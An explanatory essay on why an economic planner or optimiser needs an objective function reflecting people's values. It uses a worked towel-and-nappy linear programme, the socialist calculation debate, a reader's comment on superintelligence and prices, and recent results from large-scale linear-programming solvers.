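# Specifying Utility for Optimisation: How a Planner Could Know What People Value

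## What must a planner be told before it can optimise?

To optimise is to search the available plans for the one that scores highest on a chosen measure. The modern form of optimisation dates from the 1930s and 1940s. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), a booklet first published in Russian in 1939, showed how to divide work among factory machines to get the most out of them. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working on US Air Force planning at the Pentagon, developed his own method. Tinline recounts in *The Cult of Optimization* that it could handle an enormous range of problems, provided that someone first gave it a precise goal. By the time Koopmans (1975) surveyed the field in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, the technique had spread to animal feed, warehouses, oil refineries and electric power.

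Computers have since made the search much easier. Some argue that the scarce input is now the goal, because an optimiser needs reliable information about what people value before it can start. The lack of that information is the missing-input problem. Any planner faces this problem, whether the planner is a person, an office or a machine, if it chooses an allocation for others by comparing whole plans.

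An optimisation problem has three parts. The variables are the quantities the planner may choose, such as how many towels to make. The constraints are the limits a plan must respect, such as the labour or material available. The objective function is the rule that scores each possible plan, and the optimiser looks for the plan with the highest score. When the score is a weighted sum of the quantities and the constraints are also linear, the problem is a linear programme, the kind Kantorovich and Dantzig studied.

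Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, listed what planning a whole economy in this way would take: an objective function, complete and accurate knowledge of resources and productive capacities, and a great deal of computing time. Accurate production data are hard to get because factory managers lie about what their plants can do, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical remedy for that. But a planner who doubts a manager's figures can at least send someone to time the work, whereas no comparable check exists for the objective function.

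### Towels and nappies

Suppose a workshop makes two things. A towel takes 1 hour of labour and 2 units of cloth; a nappy takes 2 hours and 1 unit. The workshop has 100 hours and 100 units of cloth, and fractions of a towel are allowed. Let *t* be the number of towels and *n* the number of nappies. The constraints are

*t* + 2*n* ≤ 100 (labour)

2*t* + *n* ≤ 100 (cloth)

and neither quantity can be negative. For the objective function, count each nappy as 1 point and each towel as *w* points, so that the score is *wt* + *n*.

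Making 33.3 of each uses up both inputs exactly. From there, one more towel needs 2 more units of cloth, and the only way to free them is to give up 2 nappies. That is worth doing only if a towel counts for more than 2 nappies. In the other direction labour is the bottleneck: one more nappy needs 2 more hours, which costs 2 towels, and the swap pays only if a towel counts for less than half a nappy. So if *w* is above 2, the best plan is 50 towels and no nappies. If *w* is below 1/2, it is 50 nappies and no towels. Anywhere between, it is 33.3 of each. (At exactly 2 or exactly 1/2, a whole range of plans ties.)

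The hours, cloth and recipes are the same in all three cases. Nobody could work out *w* from them, because *w* is a fact about the people who will use the towels and nappies, or about whoever decides for them.

The planner needs to know only which of three intervals *w* falls in, though, not its exact value. It could even leave *w* blank, compute the three candidate plans and ask somebody to pick one. Koopmans recommended something close to this. He thought most decision makers will want to know what an objective function would make them do before they commit to it, so they should try out several and look at the results. This is good advice for two goods, but when a plan covers all the goods in an economy, people can look only at summaries. Somebody then has to fill in the detail, and Shalizi objected that this depends on values just as much as choosing between the summaries did.

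### Preference, utility and money

*w* is built from preferences. Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, started from a preference ordering, which ranks one option in every pair above the other or ranks the two as equally good. He noted that such an ordering usually has to be transitive, which means that someone who ranks plan A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

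Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. Ordinal utility gives only the order, so scores of 300, 2 and 1 for three plans are equivalent to 3, 2 and 1. Cardinal utility also gives the relative size of the gaps, just as on a temperature scale the step from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the step from 20 to 25. For one person choosing among certain outcomes, ordinal utility over whole plans is enough. In the workshop example, squaring every score doesn't change which plan wins. But when there is risk, as in a choice between 33.3 of each for certain and an even chance of 50 towels or nothing, the planner also has to know how big the gaps are.

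For some problems, a planner must be told even more. Koopmans built a deliberately stark model of a resource that people need to stay alive and that will eventually run out, so higher consumption now means fewer people later. The best plan in this model depended on where he put the zero of the utility scale, which a thermometer-like scale leaves open.

"Utility" can also mean either preference, what a person would choose or rank higher, or wellbeing, how well that person's life goes. Here it means preference. Even sensible people can prefer something that doesn't make their lives go better. Shalizi expected people to be unhappy with the outcome even if everyone agreed on a plan and the planners carried it out perfectly, because people are guessing both at what they want and at what getting it will be like.

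Economists often express the strength of a preference in money. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. If a parent would pay at most 6 for a towel and at most 4 for a nappy, *w* is 1.5. But willingness to pay also depends on how much money the parent has. A poor household may be able to offer only 2 for a nappy it badly needs, while a rich one offers 8 for a spare towel. These figures accurately measure what each household would pay, but they do not show that the towel matters more.

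A planner can look for such numbers by watching people or asking them. Preferences inferred from choices, such as buying the nappies and leaving the towel on the shelf, are called revealed preferences, and those inferred from answers to questions are called stated preferences. Neither kind measures *w* directly, because choices also depend on budgets, habits and mistakes, and giving an answer has few consequences for the speaker.

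### Shadow prices

The calculation can't produce the missing values by itself, although it does produce prices of a kind. The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would add to the best attainable score. If *w* = 1.5 and the workshop gets a 101st hour, the best plan moves from 33.3 of each to 33 towels and 34 nappies. The score loses half a point on towels and gains two thirds of a point on nappies, so the shadow price of an hour is about 0.17 points.

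The same sum for other weights gives quite different prices:

| Points for a towel (nappy = 1) | Best plan | Score | One more hour adds | One more unit of cloth adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 towels | 150 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 of each | 83.3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 33.3 of each | 66.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 50 nappies | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |

The zeros follow Koopmans's rule for linear problems that an input the best plan does not use up has a price of zero. Fifty towels need only 50 hours, which leaves 50 idle, and an extra hour would be idle too. Two more of his conditions hold in every row. At shadow prices, each good in production is worth exactly as much as its inputs, and no good is worth more than its inputs. With *w* at 3, a towel earns 3 points and uses cloth worth 3, while a nappy would earn 1 and use cloth worth 1.5.

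With these prices, a manager who knows nothing of the overall plan can tell which activities are worth running. But the prices depend on the weights, which had to be set first. The second and third rows have the same plan, machines and materials, yet cloth is worth four times as much as labour in one and the same as labour in the other. Kantorovich later renamed his version of these numbers "objectively determined valuations". Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains the change as mainly political, partly a defence against the charge of dealing in subjective value. The valuations are objective once the goal is fixed, but they cannot help to fix it.

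Values can also enter through the constraints. Suppose *w* is 3 and the management insists on at least 20 nappies. The best plan becomes 40 towels and 20 nappies, and the score falls from 150 to 140, or half a point for each required nappy. If the management thinks the rule is worth having, then setting *w* to 3 did not capture everything it values.

### The given assortment

Kantorovich avoided the need for weights by fixing the proportions in which goods were to be produced and then maximising the number of complete sets. His first example is a metal item made of two parts, which a shop can produce on three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. If every machine splits its day to make equal numbers of the two parts, the shop finishes 77 items. If the machines specialise in the parts they are relatively good at making, it finishes 86, with no new equipment.

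No value judgement is needed there, because the item takes one of each part and a surplus of either is useless. In the problem Kantorovich started with, the Plywood Trust had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood, and it wanted as much peeled wood as possible in the proportions 10, 12, 28, 36 and 14 per cent. The solution raised output by 5 per cent over the simplest division of work. The five kinds of plywood were not parts of a single item, so the percentages had to come from elsewhere. Kantorovich openly acknowledged that an enterprise had to keep to the relationship between products "set by the state". Gardner calls the plywood problem "value free" as the engineers posed it, and adds that some idea of value presumably lay behind the mix.

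In the workshop, a one-to-one ratio of towels to nappies gives 33.3 of each. A ratio of one to three gives 14.3 towels and 42.9 nappies, and a ratio of two to one gives 40 towels and 20 nappies. None of these plans produces more of both goods than another, and every plan that wastes nothing is the best one for its own ratio. Choosing the ratio therefore amounts to choosing the plan. Shalizi makes the same complaint, that fixing a ratio only pushes the problem back a step.

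Fixing the mix also builds in an odd preference. Gardner writes the planner's objective as the smallest of the quantities after scaling each by its share in the mix, so extra towels count for nothing until the matching nappies arrive. That is reasonable for the two halves of a metal part but hard to believe of household linen. The resulting prices also depend on the chosen mix. In Gardner's example, with two machines and two types of wood, a demand for equal amounts makes the first type worth exactly twice the second. If the demand is instead one unit of the first for every four of the second, any price ratio between 1 and 2 will support the plan.

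Where the state had assigned no mix, Kantorovich proposed to maximise total value in roubles, which again requires weights, in this case a rouble value for each item. Another Soviet economist, V. V. Novozhilov, fixed the quantities of final goods and minimised the labour needed to make them. Katsenelinboigen, who had worked on these models himself, objected in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986) that this requires a common measure for skilled and unskilled labour, which the model did not supply. Novozhilov's method also takes as given the quantities of final goods, which the weights were meant to determine.

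### Why "more is better" is not enough

Everyone agrees that more is better than less, and this principle rules out some plans. For example, it rules out making 30 towels and 30 nappies, since the workshop could make 33.3 of each. But it doesn't rule out any plan at the limit of what the workshop can make, from 50 nappies and no towels, through 33.3 of each, to 50 towels and no nappies. Moving between these plans always means giving up some of one good to get more of the other, so the principle can't be used to choose among them.

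Diminishing returns make the planner's task harder. Koopmans describes the usual assumption as "more is better", but less so if much is already being enjoyed. The fortieth towel then matters less than the fourth, so the planner needs a curve for each good rather than a single weight. If the score is three times the logarithm of the number of towels plus the logarithm of the number of nappies, each doubling of a given good adds the same amount. The best plan is then 37.5 towels and 25 nappies, a mixture that no fixed weights would have singled out. This plan is more realistic than 50 towels and no nappies, but the planner must know more about the users to find it.

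### Why a firm can manage and an economy cannot

Firms solve problems like this every day without any theory of value. If towels sell for 6 and nappies for 4, the workshop's owner takes *w* to be 1.5 and makes 33.3 of each. Measuring profit lets the owner compare all the options in money. Cockshott defends planning without money, but *Calculation in-Natura, from Neurath to Kantorovich* (2008) still treats profit as the standard case of a single number to maximise. Shalizi adds that a firm is made up of people with their own goals, and that getting them to pursue profit together is an achievement of management. Even so, the owner can use market prices to decide how many nappies a towel is worth.

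A planner for the whole economy cannot simply maximise profit as a firm does, because the planner sets the prices. The most profitable plan is 50 towels if it prices towels at 3 and nappies at 1, but 50 nappies if it prices them at 1 and 4. Maximising profit therefore only reflects the prices the planner chose. A deeper difficulty is that profit is money, which is a claim on things that other people make. A firm can sensibly want more of those claims, but for the economy as a whole there are no other people, so, as Shalizi puts it, it makes no sense for it to maximise "its claims on itself".

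The planner might copy its prices from a market. The socialist calculation debate was in large part about whether anything else could replace market prices. But these prices reflect what people want only to the extent that they have money to spend on it, so copying them also copies the existing distribution of income into the objective function. Shalizi considers this as much a choice of values as writing the weights by hand, and an ugly one where incomes are very unequal. Someone who thinks the existing distribution is fair would object to "ugly", but would find it harder to deny that copying the prices is a choice of values.

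Katsenelinboigen describes a scheme from Soviet theorists of the 1960s in which each enterprise maximises profit at prices set from above, and those prices are meant to make the system as a whole maximise people's satisfaction. In theory this works, but only if the higher level can write down its criterion first, since the right prices depend on it. In practice, Soviet planners applied linear programming to the steel industry, where about 60,000 consumers ordered 10,000 products from 500 producers. According to Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, administrators had set the value of each commodity in an unprincipled way, so the planners were optimising objective functions that made no sense.

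Koopmans thought that economists can invent criteria and argue about their merits, preferably after trying them out, but that the final choice belongs to a society's institutions, laws and customs, which make it "usually only implicitly and not always consistently". An optimiser can use that choice only if it is explicit and consistent enough to rank the plans.

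## Where does the argument about missing values come from?

The argument grew out of the socialist calculation debate, in which economists disagreed from 1920 onwards over whether a state that owned all the factories could decide sensibly what to make. Little of the original debate was about what people want. Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist who started it, thought a socialist state could find that out fairly well.

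### Mises and the coal mine

Mises's 1920 article appeared in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), by Pierson, Mises and colleagues. He imagined a state that gives everyone coupons for food, lodging, amusements and tobacco. People then swap goods, and a teetotaller trades away his beer. If one cigar trades for five cigarettes, the administration cannot hand out three cigarettes in place of a cigar, because whoever got the cigarettes would lose out. When the rate changes, officials learn that people now want one of the goods more strongly, and they can make more of it.

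In the workshop with the towels and nappies, Mises's officials could infer something like *w* from the swaps, but they would have no price for the cloth and the machines. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, give his reasoning in three steps. Without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market for them. Without that market, no prices reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, nobody can tell which of the many technically possible projects are worth doing. Mises thought that a farmer living alone could weigh more pasture against more hunting in his head, but that nobody could do the same for a hydroelectric scheme and a bigger coal mine.

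Kantorovich's shadow prices later filled this gap, at least in theory. But they depend on the weights, which Mises did not treat as the hard part in his article.

Mises did recognise that some things people value have no price. Someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourism. Mises saw no great difficulty here, since people can judge directly how much they care about beauty or health and weigh that against the money. This is plausible for one person considering one waterfall, but less so for an office acting for a million people who disagree about how much its beauty matters.

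### Lange's shelves

The best-known reply came from Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, in essays of 1936 and 1937. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) explain in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* that Lange held a price can be just the terms on which an alternative is available, so a planning board can set it without owners bargaining in a market. In his scheme, managers take the board's prices as given, choose the cheapest way of producing, and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. Households shop and choose jobs as usual. The board starts from any set of prices, then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up.

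Nobody in this scheme has to tell the board what a towel is worth. It watches the shelves. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Boettke and colleagues quote, recalled that economists at the time felt Lange had decisively won the argument. (By 1990 Heilbroner had decided that Mises was right.)

Lange himself was less settled. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, recounts that Lange promised in 1940 to answer Friedrich Hayek's criticisms that autumn but took about a quarter of a century to do it. When he was invited to revise his study in 1945, he told the publisher that his views had changed so much that a revision would be a poor compromise. In his eventual answer, in 1967, he wrote that his task had become much simpler because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

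The board of the 1930s learned about demand from customers as it went along, but a computer can't solve the equations until somebody enters the demand side. Lange partly conceded this, since he kept the market for consumer goods and said it would have to confirm the computed forecasts. He didn't trust present market prices to guide long-term investment, partly because investment creates new wants. His example was the television industry, which created the demand for television sets. For long-term investment, he would have planners write down an objective function, "for instance" the growth of national income, but he did not discuss why they should choose that one.

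### Hayek's "given" preferences

Later writers build on a sentence in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that if we have all the relevant information, start from "a given system of preferences" and know all the available means, the remaining problem is purely one of logic. But no single mind ever has these data for a whole society. The real problem is to make the best use of resources that various people know about, for ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know".

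The classic debate comes closest to the missing-input problem in that clause about ends, but Hayek barely develops it. His examples are a shipper who fills half-empty steamers, an estate agent who knows of passing opportunities, and somebody who knows of a machine standing partly idle. These people know about supplies and openings for trade. In his most famous example, tin becomes scarcer, and he stresses that its users needn't know whether someone has found a new use for it or a source has dried up, because they should economise either way. This is convenient for the users, but it makes things harder for a planner who wants to learn people's values, since the price alone mixes what people want with what is available.

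Ten years earlier, in his introduction to *Collectivist Economic Planning*, Hayek had made the sharper point that a planner needs rates of exchange between the things people value, which a list of priorities doesn't contain. If needs came in a strict order, so that food always went before clothing whatever the cost, running an economy would be a kind of engineering. But someone who is sure that one person's food matters more than another's clothing may still think it matters less than the clothing of ten. Likewise, one more doctor may be worth more than one more teacher, but if a doctor costs three times as much to train, three teachers may be the better choice.

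### Three complaints that travel together

Cottrell and Cockshott describe two histories of the debate. In the version that prominent economists told after the war, Mises claimed that rational planning is impossible, Hayek retreated to the weaker claim that planners could not solve all the equations, and Lange then refuted that claim. In the revised version, which Don Lavoie set out most fully in 1985, the problem is that nobody can set up the equations in the first place.

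Even the revised version doesn't distinguish ignorance of the facts of production from ignorance of what people value. A planner may also be unable to compute the best plan. We can separate these three problems by imagining them solved one at a time. With an infinitely fast computer, the workshop's planner would still get the plan wrong if the manager lied about how long a nappy takes to make. With an accurate meter on every machine as well, the planner would know exactly what the workshop can make but still wouldn't know *w*.

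Production is not entirely separate from values. The workshop's 100 hours of labour was a constraint in the problem, but how long people will work depends partly on what they would rather be doing.

Not everyone agrees on which kind of ignorance is worst for a planner. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel review ways to gather technical data and to formulate a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's utilities into one ranking. They conclude that the most intractable problem is getting managers to report accurately what their plants can do, rather than learning what people value. They add that this problem is not unique to central planning.

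### Shalizi on planners' preferences

Shalizi's 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* gives the fullest version of the argument about missing values. Most of the essay is about how long the calculation would take, but Shalizi then asks who would supply the objective function. His first answer is that no human being could.

The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods, and even a thousand locations would bring the number of goods to 12 billion. A planner who set one weight a second without stopping would need about 380 years. Shalizi expects that planners would in practice make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule. A team could share the work, but it would have to decide how to divide it, and whoever sets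 the weights for shoes would have to use the same scale as whoever sets them for medicines.

The count overstates how many weights are needed. It includes ball bearings, which need no weight of their own because their value follows from what they help to make. A single rule might also cover winter coats in every cold city. But even if nine in ten entries dropped out, more than a billion would remain. A better answer to Shalizi is that no shopper holds all these weights either. Shoppers need views only about things they might buy, so the difficulty arises for anyone who tries to write down the whole function in one place.

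People also disagree, and Shalizi knows of no way to reconcile them that satisfies everybody (voting has well-known paradoxes). Citizens who vote on complete plans face the same impossible task as the solitary planner, and must also listen to each other's views. Voting on summaries leaves the problem to the officials who fill in the details, whom Shalizi compares to a decoder for a compressed file. A dictator would avoid the disagreement but would have no more real preferences about 12 million products than anyone else.

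Since people may dislike even the plan they asked for, Shalizi concludes that citizens need some way to respond while officials carry it out, and that the essential feedback is what sells and what doesn't. Stocks of unsold goods can sometimes show this as well as prices can, which is close to Lange's shelves, and Shalizi credits both Lange and Hayek with the point. He says that any better way of settling planners' preferences is, for now, conjecture, but he has no proof that one is impossible.

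### A reader's comment

In early 2026 a reader commented on a podcast episode from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The speakers had discussed whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make prices less important for organising an economy. The reader thought the speakers had missed the distinction between the computation a market does and the information its prices elicit, both about the outside world and about people's values and inner states. The reader thought superintelligence would do the computation pretty well but the eliciting less well, and "plausibly not well at all".

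In the commenter's example, a buyer today relies on a carpenter to know what resources a chair takes, but a superintelligence could model wood and tools well enough not to need him. It would still have to model the reader from the outside to know how much the reader would want in return for driving a taxi, editing a podcast or digging a trench. The commenter allows that some future technology might manage this, perhaps by taking a brain apart and reassembling it, but doubts that the process would leave the person as productive as before. They also make an exception for a single unified system, or a set of perfectly aligned ones, where getting the information is an ordinary communication task.

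The commenter was asked what was left for the market to compute, and described two steps. The first is to document how every person would act in every circumstance, and the second is to work out what happens when all those people interact with each other and with the weather. Even someone with perfect knowledge of themselves and everyone else would still have to do a calculation if asked about driving for Uber at seven tonight.

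This was an offhand remark by someone who had not finished the episode, but it separates computing from eliciting more cleanly than Hayek did. It also shifts from what people value to a record of what they would do. These differ whenever people choose out of habit, by mistake or because they lack money, so a planner with the complete record would know how everyone behaves without yet knowing what to maximise.

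### The argument as premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. An optimiser cannot rank plans until somebody gives it an objective function.
2. The objective function should reflect what the people affected by the plan value.
3. Computers are, or soon will be, fast enough to find a near-best plan once they have the objective function and the constraints.
4. A planner can find out the facts of production by measuring and inspecting.
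5. A planner can find out what people value only from their choices and their statements.
6. Choices and statements, even together, do not tell the planner enough to settle the objective function, because they are too few, too costly to collect, dishonest or open to more than one reading.
7. Even a planner who knew each person's values would need a further judgement to combine them into one score, and more data would not supply it.

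Therefore knowledge of what people value, and not computing, is the scarce input.

Judging by these texts, none of the people above held all of these premises. Hayek rejected premise 4 because he thought that much knowledge of production by its nature cannot enter into statistics. Shalizi rejected premise 3 in 2012. Mises would probably have rejected premise 6 for cigars and cigarettes. The Forethought commenter largely accepts premises 3 and 4, but premise 5 might fail one day because a brain scan would be neither a choice nor a statement.

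Premise 2 is a moral claim, and a planner who only wants tanks can ignore it. Premise 6 is a matter of degree. In the workshop, the planner needed to know only which of three intervals *w* fell in, and a rough survey might be enough for that. The conclusion is also a comparison, so it would be wrong if false production figures usually made the planner fail long before anyone's values mattered, as Albert and Hahnel's ranking suggests.

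### What a planner can learn from a shop

The planners' most direct answer to premise 6 is to keep shops where people buy consumer goods. Cottrell and Cockshott propose paying people in labour tokens, an idea taken from Marx. An hour's work earns an hour's token, less tax. A token buys consumer goods and then expires, so nobody can lend it out or buy a factory with it. Every good is labelled with its labour content, which is all the labour that went into making it and its materials. A marketing authority then raises or lowers the price, in tokens, until the stock just sells.

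Suppose a unit of cloth contains half an hour of labour. A towel then contains 2 hours and a nappy 2.5. If towels sell out at 3 tokens and nappies sell only when the price drops to 2, people are giving up 1.5 hours for each hour in a towel and 0.8 for each hour in a nappy. The planners make more towels and fewer nappies next time, and keep adjusting until both ratios are close to 1. They do this without an official setting *w* or households filling in forms.

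Mises argued in a later book that a socialist state, unable to work out costs, would have to decide questions of demand on its citizens' behalf. The token scheme is also meant to answer that argument, using labour content as a proxy for cost. Mises had already objected to measuring cost this way, because an hour of painting is not equivalent to an hour of sweeping and some goods use more raw material than others. Cottrell and Cockshott think they can handle both problems. If incomes are fairly equal, as they openly assume, their scheme seems to capture the relevant values for everyday goods, without the rich household's 8 for a spare towel outbidding the poor one's 2 for a nappy.

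Cottrell and Cockshott leave the split of labour between personal consumption, collective services and investment to democratic politics, rather than to what people buy in the shop. They also distrust the usual practice of discounting future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. Critics of the British government's assessment of a tidal barrage across the Severn complained that this made almost free electricity thirty years ahead count for almost nothing. Cottrell and Cockshott would rather have people use their judgement, and they consider it a virtue of socialism that it need not reduce such questions to maximising one number. That may well be wise, but it leaves an optimiser with nothing to maximise on these questions until politics supplies an objective.

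In Albert and Hahnel's participatory economics, households instead request what they want to consume over the coming year, workplaces propose what they will produce, and a board publishes provisional prices. Everyone then revises over several rounds until the requests and proposals match. Neighbourhood and larger councils request things people use together, such as parks, so the scheme covers some public goods that shops could not. But it relies on people knowing what they will want months ahead, and councils still have to settle disagreements over shared goods.

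| Scheme | Public goods | Future people | People with little to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange's posted prices | Missed by the shelves; planners must add them | Left to investment policy | Count for little unless the state evens out incomes |
| Cottrell and Cockshott's labour tokens | Left to politics | Left to politics | Count about equally if they work; otherwise depend on the communal fund |
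| Participatory economics' requests | Covered through councils | Covered only if people now speak up for them | Count according to effort, with allowances for need |

Lange also suggested a way to help people with little to spend. Once a society is rich enough that people would take hardly any more bread if it were free, it could give bread away, and in time all the necessities. The board would then lose the price as a source of information and have only the quantities people take home.

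### Are values there to be collected?

Economists in the Austrian tradition of Mises and Hayek think that talk of collecting values misdescribes what values are. Kiesling, in *AI and Economic Calculation*, draws on a 2023 paper by Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela about "technosocialism" to separate computation, which is the processing of data, from economic calculation, in which a person uses prices to judge what he or she would give up by using something one way rather than another. For Kiesling, knowledge consists of perception, interpretation and judgement, and data come into being only when people act on that knowledge by buying and selling. In her view, then, there is no ready-made stock of data about values for a planner to gather, however good the machines. She quotes Stephen Phelan, who points out that people have always given AI systems their goals in advance, whether winning at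 chess or not hitting a pedestrian.

This can mean two things. The milder reading is that people often find out what they want only when they face a real choice, and that the answer soon goes out of date. A planner could respond by offering people real choices and continuing to observe what they choose. On the stronger reading, there is no fact about what someone values until they choose. Premise 6 then understates the problem, because the answer that the data are supposed to reveal doesn't exist yet. The Forethought commenter assumes the opposite, that each person has a fixed (perhaps partly random) pattern of response that someone could in principle write down. The Uber example fits both readings, because a person who has to do calculations before answering may be working out an answer that was already settled, or may be making up their mind.

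On either reading, the objection applies much more strongly to Lange's computer of 1967, which would need data on demand before anyone had gone shopping, than to his board of the 1930s or the token shop. In the token shop, people give up hours of their own work for a towel in front of them, much as they give up wages for one under capitalism. The Austrians object mainly to how production for such a shop is organised, since no owners bid against each other for machines and, they argue, nobody discovers better uses for them. Cottrell and Cockshott would set aside a share of society's labour for experiments with new products and methods, under two or more separate agencies so that an inventor rejected by one can try another.

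## Is computing the plan still the obstacle?

Premise 3 is that computers are, or soon will be, fast enough to find a near-best plan. Shalizi rejected this in 2012, estimating in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that a single plan for the Soviet economy would take about a thousand years to compute. Solvers have since handled a linear programme with more variables than that plan in about half an hour. But the premise is less secure for real economies, because they aren't linear.

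### The thousand-year estimate

Shalizi began with the best guarantee then available for linear programmes, which comes from interior-point methods. These move through the middle of the set of possible plans instead of along its edges. With *n* variables, *m* constraints and a plan within *ε* of the best, they need a number of arithmetic steps that is at most proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

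If the constraints grow in proportion to the number of variables, *n*, the time needed to compute a plan grows like *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, good commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes, enough to cover the 12 million Soviet products. Shalizi generously rounded that time down to one second. Even then, counting each product separately in a thousand places raises the number of variables to 12 billion and the time to 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

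Accepting a rougher plan would hardly help, because *ε* affects the computing time only through a logarithm. Computing only the prices and leaving the rest to firms wouldn't help either, since as far as anyone knew the prices were as hard to find as the plan. A computer 30 billion times faster would require about 35 doublings of speed, or half a century at the historical rate.

The estimate applies a worst-case rate of growth to a real running time that was far below the worst case. For 12 million variables, the worst-case formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ steps, which would take a machine doing a hundred billion steps a second roughly two million years. Desktop software needed minutes, so there was little reason to expect the next thousandfold increase to follow the worst-case rate.

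### What solvers can do now

The newer solvers for very large problems mostly use first-order methods, which take many steps that each need little computation instead of a few that need a lot. Interior-point methods, by contrast, solve a huge system of equations at every step. Lu and Applegate (2024), in *Scaling up linear programming with PDLP*, explain that this takes much more memory than storing the problem and is hard to split among processors. Their solver, Google's PDLP, mainly multiplies the table of coefficients by lists of numbers, a task that suits graphics processors (GPUs).

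In rough outline, the solver would start in the workshop with the towels and nappies from any plan and any prices for labour and cloth. It raises the planned output of a product that is worth more than its inputs at those prices, and lowers the output of one that is worth less. Then it raises the price of an input that the plan overuses, lowers the price of one that lies idle, and repeats. Lange's board was supposed to do something very similar, but the solver's shortages occur only in the calculation. With these steps alone, the plan and the prices tend to circle the answer without settling on it, and the basic method solved only 113 of 383 test problems to moderate accuracy. PDLP therefore averages its recent plans and prices from time to time and restarts from the average.

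Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tried PDLP on eleven very large problems and solved eight of them to within 1 per cent of the best score, each within six days on a single machine. One of the eight, with 1.2 billion variables, gives a lower limit on the length of a tour of 100 million stars. It took 21 hours. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, spread a related method over many GPUs and solved the same problem in ten minutes. These are some of their results:

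| Problem | Variables | Constraints | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping 34 commodities | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 76 | 32 minutes |
| Shipping, with more constraints | 8 billion | 101 million | 12 | 4.1 hours |
| Tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 8 | 10 minutes |
| Learning from records of clicks | 259 million | 150 million | 8 | 10.4 hours |
| Locating sources of heat | 32 million | 16 million | 8 | 8 hours |

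The largest problem has more variables than the 12 billion that Shalizi thought would take a thousand years, but it is much simpler than an economy. Deza and colleagues invented it, and nearly all of its variables are possible shipments from 20,000 factories to 20,000 warehouses. A plan that balances supply and use for every product in every place would need around 12 billion constraints, about seventy times as many as the star problem has. It would need more variables too, about 12 trillion if any product could be shipped between any two of the thousand places. The 32 minutes also exclude the time needed to prepare the input. Adding processors doesn't always help. On another shipping problem, four GPUs were slightly slower than one because they had to keep exchanging numbers.

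Some problems with a trillion variables can already be solved. *ECLIPSE* (Basu, Ghoting and colleagues, 2020) reports solving one at LinkedIn within 12 hours, using up to 800 worker processes. Its leading example is choosing which members to suggest to each other as contacts. Each member's suggestions form a separate block, and shared limits, such as a minimum number of invitations overall, tie the blocks together. Once the solver has assigned a weight to each shared limit, it can work out every block separately.

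Shalizi considered whether an economy could be divided into pieces like this and decided that it couldn't, because all production needs labour. But a solver can handle one shared input by putting a price on it. It is harder to handle the way products depend on one another, since steel goes into machines that make steel, and nobody has shown that a whole economy can be divided as easily as LinkedIn's problem.

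### Why the worst case can mislead

A worst-case bound must cover every possible table of coefficients, including those no factory would produce. Dantzig's simplex method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, call it highly effective on small and medium-sized problems.

Most entries in real tables are zero. A coat needs cloth, thread and buttons, but hardly any of the other 12 million products. In the problem with 13.6 billion variables, each variable has about three coefficients. In each of 4,600 rounds, the solver went through all 41 billion coefficients about twice, for a total of about 4 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Shalizi's formula would allow about 3 × 10³⁵ steps for a problem of this size.

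Most variables also end up at zero. If a linear programme has a best plan, it has one that uses no more products than there are constraints. With two constraints, the workshop never needs to make more than two products, however many designs it considers. A solver can therefore start with a small selection of variables, adding others only when they would improve the plan. *Very Large-Scale Linear Programming* (1992) describes an airline crew-scheduling problem with 12,753,313 variables, about the number of Soviet products. The procedure solved a series of small subproblems, and its running time grew little with the number of variables.

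Small problems can also be hard. The largest shipping problem has about 430 times as many variables as the heat problem, but the heat problem used more processor time in total. Deza and colleagues could not solve a version of the heat problem with the same dimensions but fewer temperature readings. So nobody can promise that a particular economy's plan would be quick to compute until they have tried it.

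### Fixed costs

A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel, a crew and a runway no matter how few people are on board. Linear programming can't represent this, because it assumes that half the output takes half the inputs. Shalizi thought such fixed requirements were very common and a problem for planners.

Suppose that *w* is 1.5 and that, before making any nappies, the workshop must set up a machine, which spoils 20 units of cloth. If the workshop makes both products, its best plan is 20 towels and 40 nappies, which scores 70. Every small change to that plan lowers the score, so a method that improves the plan bit by bit will stop there. But making only towels avoids the set-up and gives 50 towels, which score 75. The plan halfway between these two, 35 towels and 20 nappies, is impossible because it would take 110 units of cloth. Mathematicians call a problem non-convex when a mixture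 of two possible plans can be impossible.

With one set-up, the planner only has to compare two cases, but 30 set-ups give about a billion combinations, and no known method is always drastically faster than checking them all.

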